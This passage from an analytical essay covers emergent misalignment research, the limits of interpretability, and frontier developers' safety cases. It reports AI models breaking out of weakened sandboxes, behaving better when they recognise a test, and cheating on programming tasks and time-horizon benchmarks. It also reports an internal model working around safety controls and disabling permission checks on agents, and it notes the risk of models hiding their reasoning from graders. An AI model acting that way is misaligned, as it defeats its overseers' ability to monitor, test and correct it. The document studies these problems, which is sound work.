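Three of the top five heads were the same in all three copies. If each copy's top five were chosen at random, the expected number in common would be about 0.001. This overlap is good evidence that the copies use some of the same mechanisms, although they all started from the same network and the test used only nine questions. Between 11% and 23% of answers remained misaligned, so these heads don't account for the whole effect.

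### Predictions on new data and new models

If researchers have found the mechanism, they should be able to predict results for data and models they haven't tried. The toxic persona feature passed some tests of this kind. Wang and colleagues had ranked the features using models trained on insecure code and obviously wrong advice, and this feature also identified the models trained on subtly wrong advice.

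The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning. When the team mixed bad examples into good data, the feature strengthened noticeably with only 5% bad examples, but tests found no misaligned answers until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o to cheat on programming tests. It gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the feature was stronger than in a model that didn't cheat. Separate tests found that the cheating model was more likely to give confident answers that depended on tools it didn't have. The stronger feature was a sign of a real problem, but it didn't show what the problem was. A developer who sees the warning at 5% also can't tell from it whether the finished model will be harmful.

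Li and colleagues tried to predict, before fine-tuning, which questions would produce harmful answers afterwards. They recorded the original model's activations on the training examples and on 822 test questions, then measured how far each question was from the average training example. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect match, compared with −0.07 for the original models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

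The correlation of −0.73 overstates the method's precision for a single question. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance, grouped them in sets of up to 20, and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the variation between individual questions. If the relationship is a straight line with independent scatter, a correlation of −0.73 across groups of 20 implies a correlation of only about −0.23 across single questions. They also reported the layer with the strongest correlation, though many other layers showed the pattern. The distance ranks questions by risk within one fine-tuned model but doesn't give the overall rate of harmful answers, which a developer would most like to know.

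Other predictions failed. In the models that Vetter and colleagues studied, how much a feature shifted during fine-tuning did not predict how much misalignment it would cause when added. The features that caused the most misalignment were not always good at removing it when subtracted. In Qwen and Gemma 2, for example, subtracting the most harmful feature did not correct the fine-tuned models across subjects.

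To test where the features come from, the same team searched a million web documents for those that activated the harmful features most, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably bring out misaligned characters, though it might be expected to if models learn such characters from this kind of text. Fine-tuning did cause misalignment after a language model rewrote the same content as questions and answers, so the format or wording of the text matters as well as its subject.

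Li and colleagues also tested the effect of format. They rewrote bad medical advice and a data set of unpopular tastes in art and music as computer code, keeping the content, and they rewrote insecure code as advice. On average, the code versions produced about half as much misalignment as the advice versions.

The most serious failure concerned a supposedly general direction for misalignment. In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues calculated this direction by subtracting a model's average activations during aligned answers from those during misaligned answers. Models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice had similar directions, with a cosine similarity mostly above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Removing one model's direction from other models also made them more aligned, which suggested that a developer might find the direction once and use it to correct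 many models.

Li and colleagues tested this outside the original data sets with Olmo-3.1-32B, another openly available model. The directions for medical and financial advice were again similar, at 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular, at −0.04. The version trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code version more than tripled it, to 15.28%, so using that direction as a general safeguard would have made the fault worse.

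Repairing a model through further training has also proved less predictable than it first appeared. Wang and colleagues restored the misaligned GPT-4o almost completely with 35 training steps of four correct answers each, even when the answers were about health and the original fault was in code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similarly rapid recovery in Qwen2.5-14B after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. But their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared once they matched the lengths. This shows that an apparent repair can depend on something as superficial as length, though it doesn't overturn the GPT-4o result, which used different data.

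Rao and colleagues also looked for a sudden turn in the direction of the parameter changes, which earlier work had reported as an internal sign of misalignment. It appeared in the first round of bad training but not in later rounds, so a developer couldn't use it to tell when a model's behaviour had changed.

### Whether interpretability can supply causal models

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they produce their outputs. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued that researchers must understand how models work internally before the models become much more powerful. He wrote that AI is not used in many safety-critical applications because nobody can fully set the limits of its behaviour, and that Anthropic aims to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

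Research on persona features gives this hope some support. Wang and colleagues found sparse autoencoders more useful than simpler methods because they quickly produced ideas to test in experiments. But the team acknowledges that this was an easy case. They already knew what behaviour to look for, could reproduce it easily, and were comparing a model before and after brief fine-tuning. An auditor looking for an unknown fault would have none of these advantages.

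Other results have been less encouraging. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoder features were worse than a simple linear probe at recognising harmful requests, especially ones unlike the training examples. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority. Anthropic researchers who traced the steps behind a model's individual outputs in 2025 said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

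Several explanations can also fit the same network. The point (2, 2) on a graph can be written as 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) or as 2 × (1, 1). If the axes stood for "sarcastic" and "advice", the first version would use two features and the second a single feature for sarcastic advice. A sparse autoencoder favours short sums, but the features available to it depend on its size and training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists duplicate features and features that change with the random seed among the method's known problems.

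Explanations in terms of a network's components have the same difficulty. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) listed possible explanations for very small networks that compute simple logical functions, and found that many different sets of components can reproduce the same behaviour and that one set can have several interpretations. Researchers can already reduce emergent misalignment by subtracting a toxic persona, restoring an assistant feature or replacing attention heads, but experiments so far don't show whether these interventions act on one mechanism or several.

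Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation. They argue that if fine-tuning simply gave a model an evil character, the model should behave like one instructed to be evil. In four models fine-tuned on insecure code, harmfulness fell with distance from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75. When they instead instructed the original models to be evil, the correlation averaged −0.08, but the values ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. In Olmo, the instruction gave almost the same correlation as fine-tuning.

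A supporter of the persona explanation could also reply that fine-tuning activates the character more strongly on questions that resemble the training data. That would fit the results, but it would make the explanation less informative unless supporters can predict which questions will activate the character. Distance from the training data gives a prediction without mentioning characters, but it doesn't explain why answers to nearby questions are malicious rather than merely wrong.

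Some researchers think the negative results apply only to certain uses. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to acting on known concepts, such as harmful requests, but useful for discovering unknown ones. The persona features were one such discovery. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts a network's behaviour and lets people control it.

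Scanlan's flutter coefficients don't describe every vortex around a bridge deck, but engineers can use them because they know which deck shape and wind speeds the measurements cover. Researchers can measure what happens when they add or remove a feature in a language model, but they can't yet say for which models, training data and questions the result will hold. Li and colleagues found one limit of the shared misalignment direction only when they applied it to a model and it made the answers worse.

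## Frontier language models: what developers' safety claims rest on

Researchers can't yet predict how training will change a language model, but developers release new ones every few weeks and publish their reasons for considering them safe. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on pre-release tests, for its model Claude Opus 5.5. On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines on the evidence developers should assemble before they continue training their most capable models. Both companies have since updated their arguments, which draw on a model's behavior in tests, its internal activity, and the protections around it.

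### What the developers claim

Several main claims in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 are about what the model can't do. Anthropic treats it as able to help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but not as able to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Its evidence is that Opus 5.5 performed much like an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and had several of the same disqualifying weaknesses. Anthropic also sees no indication that Opus 5.5 can develop new kinds of cyberattack.

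In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues called this type of reasoning an inability argument. A model can't cause a harm if it can't do the work involved, whatever its tendencies. The argument doesn't require a theory of how the model works, but it assumes that the testers drew out the model's full ability. It no longer holds once a later model can do the work.

In September, Anthropic said that its measures did not show AI doubling the pace of its research, a threshold in its safety policy. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, later estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at 1.88 times, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28. METR's estimate was for a newer internal model. Because the interval includes 2, it doesn't support a confident claim that the pace had or hadn't doubled. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos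 5.2 on 9 November, it still said that using this model did not double the pace. The next day, it disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

Thezvi also complains that Anthropic has not made clear which test results would cross its thresholds for biology and hacking. The reactor rule, by contrast, sets an exact limit of 2,200 °F.

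Other claims concern misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users intend. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 says that such disclosures made the company less certain, so it now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low".

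Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with eight claims. One is that Anthropic would very likely have noticed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. It bases this on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with adversarially designed training, the particular training it used, and its alignment tests. Another is that the company has considered enough kinds of threat. A hazard analysis depends on the same assumption, which was false at Tacoma Narrows.

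The developers acknowledge limits to many of their claims:

| Ground | Developer | Claim | Acknowledged limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Anthropic | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" |
| Tests | Anthropic | Unnoticed, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe" |
| Protections | Anthropic | Nobody has found a critical way around Opus 5.5's safeguards | The safeguards also block harmless requests |
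| Protections | OpenAI | Several layers together limit harm | "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" |

The last row comes from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November.

Evidence from a model's internal activity plays a supporting role in developers' safety claims. In the card for Mythos 5.1, analyses of this activity appear in a section on whether the alignment tests are reliable. Barez and colleagues describe a gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

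### Models that recognise a test

A test result carries over to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. Language models can sometimes tell a test from real use, because tests tend to contain artificial details, such as a convenient opportunity to misbehave or a company with no history.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each at random, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The same year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion of being tested in about 13% of transcripts from its automated alignment tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, two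 versions of one model, voiced such suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The rates of voiced suspicion count only what a model writes, so they could miss tests it recognises without mentioning them.

The same models did well in a test of whether they would break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a program. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and gave the models more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping.

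| Model | Scenarios in which it used credentials or files outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The last two models differ by about four scenarios, which is well within chance, but the fall from 39% is far too large to be chance. Newer models may stay within the boundary more reliably, or they may more often detect scenarios designed to make them cross it. Both explanations fit the scores but predict different behaviour in real use. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, except that here the model itself may detect the difference between the test and real use.

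In 2025, OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, and the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. After the training, the model also mentioned more often that it was being tested. By altering its written reasoning, the researchers found that awareness of a test reduced covert actions and unawareness increased them, so at least part of the improvement might not carry over outside tests.

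A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a developer starts with a 20% chance that a model has severe hidden misalignment, and its tests would expose such a model 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the model passes, the remaining chance is

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 4.8%

If the model recognises so many tests that they would expose it only 30% of the time, the same clean result leaves a 14.9% chance. The developer can't tell from the result which calculation applies.

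Researchers can intervene on a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal representations linked to this recognition in Sonnet 4.5, and misaligned behaviour sometimes increased. Such experiments make practical use of evidence from a model's internals, but they work only if researchers have found the right representations.

Developers can also monitor models in ordinary use. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company, it found the model working around safety controls or launching other agents with permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This is better evidence about daily work than the sandbox scores are, because a model has less reason to treat that work as a test. It is weaker evidence about rare, high-stakes situations, which may not have come up. Mythos 5.1 was also among the most capable models Anthropic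 had tested at controlling its written reasoning and completing side tasks undetected, which Anthropic considers weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognize that they are being tested, and to set thresholds that block further work if crossed, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI also says that the automated graders used in training should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If they did, training might teach the model to hide incriminating thoughts instead of changing its actions. A threshold based on how often a model says it suspects a test carries a similar risk, because a developer could meet it with a model that suspects a test but doesn't say so.

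### One model, three measurements

Even when testers can see what a model did, they have to decide how to score it. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is how long a skilled person needs to complete it. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated.

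METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer. If the odds halve each time the length doubles, the curve is

p / (1 − p) = h / t

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and h is the time horizon. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks. It solves 40 honestly, fails 30, and passes the other 30 by cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | Time horizon |
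|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 40% | 11 hours |
| Left out | 57% | 21 hours |
| Counts as success | 70% | 37 hours |

The time horizon more than triples even though the model did nothing differently. METR's highest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was more than 24 times its lowest. METR's tests also include few tasks that take a person days, so the higher figures rely on extrapolation.

Counting cheating as failure best estimates how much legitimate work a customer would get. That estimate could be dangerously low for an argument that a model lacks a capability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it properly. More attempts would reduce the statistical uncertainty in each figure but would not determine which one to use.

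### Protections outside the model

Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers, separate systems that judge whether to block a request, to handle dangerous requests. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ only in these safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable's stricter classifiers allow the company to offer it to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The case for general release therefore depends on the classifiers rather than on the model being unable to help an attacker.

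With Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily adopted what it calls a wider safety margin against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards). A wider margin blocks requests that look only somewhat suspicious, so it also stops more legitimate work. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. An engineer can calculate how much extra load a cable will hold, but a developer who tests a classifier against known jailbreaks has no comparable measure of how much cleverer an attack it would withstand.

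Anthropic also uses a monitor that prompts Claude, immediately after it answers, to assess whether the conversation was harmful. The monitor doesn't block anything. BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that on Claude Fable 5 it caught 78% of the conversations flagged by a more expensive classifier, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Both systems could miss the same conversations, so the true detection rates may be lower.

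If one conversation in 10,000 is seriously harmful, 10 million conversations include 1,000 such cases. With a 94% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor would flag 940 of them, along with about 100,000 harmless conversations. Fewer than one flag in 100 would be a serious case, so Anthropic would need a second stage to sort the flags. The monitor looks for misuse by people, and its results would be poor evidence about misalignment in Claude itself, because the same model produces the answer and the assessment.

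OpenAI describes using four layers of protection so that if one fails, the others can still help. It relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is least certain of a model's alignment, and gives alignment more weight once the model has wider access. It no longer trusts sandboxing alone, and looks for weaknesses by having strong models try to break out of its training systems.

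If each of four layers independently missed one dangerous action in 10, all four would miss one in 10,000. But if one dangerous action in 100 exploited a weakness all four shared, they would miss at least one in 100. Butler and Finelli objected to multiplying the failure rates of separately written flight programs for the same reason. A model that was good at concealment could defeat both alignment tests and monitors, so a developer has to test the layers together.

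By December, OpenAI was proposing capability limits that developers could exceed only after proving their safeguards adequate. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI finds monitoring harder as capabilities grow. Such a limit would work like a validated range for the safeguards.

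OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives that text a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and better predictions lower it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that different laboratories' values are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Two models could therefore have the same perplexity even if only one is within the range where the safeguards work. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published values, which come from its internal code.

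### What a safety case needs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* takes as its ideal the safety case used in engineering, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. As Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers did. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations in 1992, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

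*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a traditional safety case as beginning with a broad claim, such as that an aircraft's control system is acceptably safe. Engineers divide this into claims about components and operating conditions, and support each with evidence such as a proof or a test.

One method they use is a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. Suppose a car loses its brakes if both hydraulic circuits fail or the pedal linkage breaks. Each circuit fails on one trip in 10,000, independently of the other, and the linkage breaks on one trip in 10 million. The chance of losing the brakes is then

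(10⁻⁴)² + 10⁻⁷ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁷

per trip. The linkage accounts for most of it, so the engineer knows which part to improve and what evidence to collect.

Developers of a language model choose a training objective and discover the model's abilities after training. As with the aircraft networks, they can't trace a requirement, such as "never help to make a weapon", to particular parameters.

The design of frontier models also keeps changing. A traditional safety case stays largely valid until the next design change or certification, but Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within about ten weeks. Lee and colleagues add that a company using someone else's model may not control when the model changes, so the system in use can differ from the one the company assessed.

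Developers also lack a settled list of failure modes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built tests and monitoring based on those failures, and then restored limited access. This is a reasonable way to extend the list, but it finds failures only after they have happened.

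OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". Its guidelines draw more on how engineering organisations manage safety than on engineering calculations. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the training run. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, and managers' performance reviews would cover safety. Tamper-proof records would help investigators after an incident. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, and not later use of the model.

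These measures address some of the organisational failures behind the loss of Columbia, where engineers' doubts never fully reached the managers. But the managers with a veto would all work for OpenAI, whereas a reactor's owner has to persuade a regulator.

A formal safety case can also create false confidence. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify the danger properly and had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades.

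Thezvi sees a related risk in how Anthropic updates its alignment argument. For each model, the company states what has changed since the last full report. Mythos 5.2's stronger abilities weakened several claims, including the one about covert capabilities, but Anthropic judged that it had enough other support for its conclusions. Thezvi broadly accepts that judgement, but fears that the company could keep dismissing small changes long after the whole argument has stopped being credible. The reactor rule guards against this by requiring owners to add up the sizes of successive errors in the peak temperature. Anthropic words its claims with terms such as "unlikely", which can't be added up this way.

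### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to supply the missing physical argument instead of managing without it. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a framework called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- A world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that others can check.

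The system can still include an untrusted black-box network that proposes plans, but the verifier accepts a plan only if it can show that the plan meets the specification in the world model. This is similar to the runtime monitor for a taxiing aircraft, but applied to actions whose consequences are harder to predict.

Balancing an electricity grid is the kind of job that might suit this approach. Britain's grid runs at 50 Hz and should normally stay between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz. If a power station suddenly disconnects, the frequency initially falls at a rate of

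f₀P / (2E)

where f₀ is 50 Hz, P is the lost power and E is the energy stored in the spinning generators. With a loss of 1,000 MW and 150,000 MJ of stored energy, the frequency falls by 0.17 Hz per second and reaches the lower limit in three seconds. The verifier could reject any plan that doesn't provide 1,000 MW of backup within that time, without examining how a network produced the plan.

As with the proofs for aircraft networks, the guarantee carries over to the grid only if the world model is right. If the verifier shows that the probability of harm in the model is at most ε, and there is a probability δ that the model or the specification leaves out something important, then

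probability of harm ≤ ε + δ

A proof that makes ε one in a billion achieves little if δ is one in 100. On 9 August 2019, a lightning strike in England led to the loss of two large generators and some smaller ones, whose combined output exceeded the roughly 1,000 MW of backup. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and automatic systems cut off about a million customers. A correct proof that the grid could survive any loss of up to 1,000 MW would not have prevented these power cuts.

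Andrew Dickson raised a broader form of this objection in 2024. He argued that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has a model of people and society detailed enough for a proof about them to mean much. Even a good model would need accurate data on the current state of the world. The problem is severe for a general-purpose assistant, because whether an answer causes harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, which no equation of motion describes. Writing the specification is just as difficult, because people disagree about what counts as harm.

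Supporters can reply that many valuable uses don't require a model of society. A grid controller, for example, needs the laws of electricity, limits on equipment and cautious assumptions about demand. The world model can also leave details uncertain, as long as its range of possibilities includes what happens. This reply is convincing for systems with physical inputs and a limited set of actions. It does not provide a safety argument for Claude or GPT, and restricting AI to narrow uses would give up much of what their customers pay for.

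The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is testing how far the narrow approach can go. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple set up, originally combined mathematical tools for modelling and proof, machine learning, and trial applications in fields such as energy, telecommunications and healthcare. In late 2025, ARIA dropped a plan to fund a dedicated organisation for the machine-learning work and put more emphasis on the mathematical tools. These tools could reduce the work of producing world models and proofs, but showing that a particular world model is complete would still take measurement and experience in the field concerned.

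### Medicines and statistical evidence

Doctors often rely on treatments that nobody can fully explain. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that they prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and that how lithium affects mood is still uncertain. He argued that showing a medical AI system is accurate and reliable can be more important than explaining its outputs. On this view, careful trials and continued monitoring could also justify using a language model.

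A randomised trial measures a drug's effect without a theory of how it works, but it has limited power to find rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about one in 1,000 on its frequency. At a rate just under that, the drug could still harm almost 1,000 people in every million who take it. Regulators therefore continue to collect reports of side effects after approval. The painkiller rofecoxib went on sale in 1999, and tens of millions of people had taken it by 2004, when its maker withdrew it after a longer trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

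The comparison with medicine works best for frequent, limited harms such as wrong answers or broken code. Developers can measure these harms in large numbers, compare versions by assigning users at random, and withdraw a model within hours. Lee and colleagues recommend this more flexible kind of safety case, which developers keep updating with statistical evidence and results from use.

Drug-style trials and monitoring work less well for the risks behind the developers' strongest claims. Unlike a drug, which remains the same molecule from the trial to the pharmacy, a language model may be several versions old by the time researchers finish a long study. It may also recognise the study and behave better during it, which a patient's liver can't do. Monitoring also requires that people survive the early failures and can correct them. Anthropic's risk report treats reversible and irreversible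 threats separately, and for an irreversible catastrophe there might be no early cases to count.
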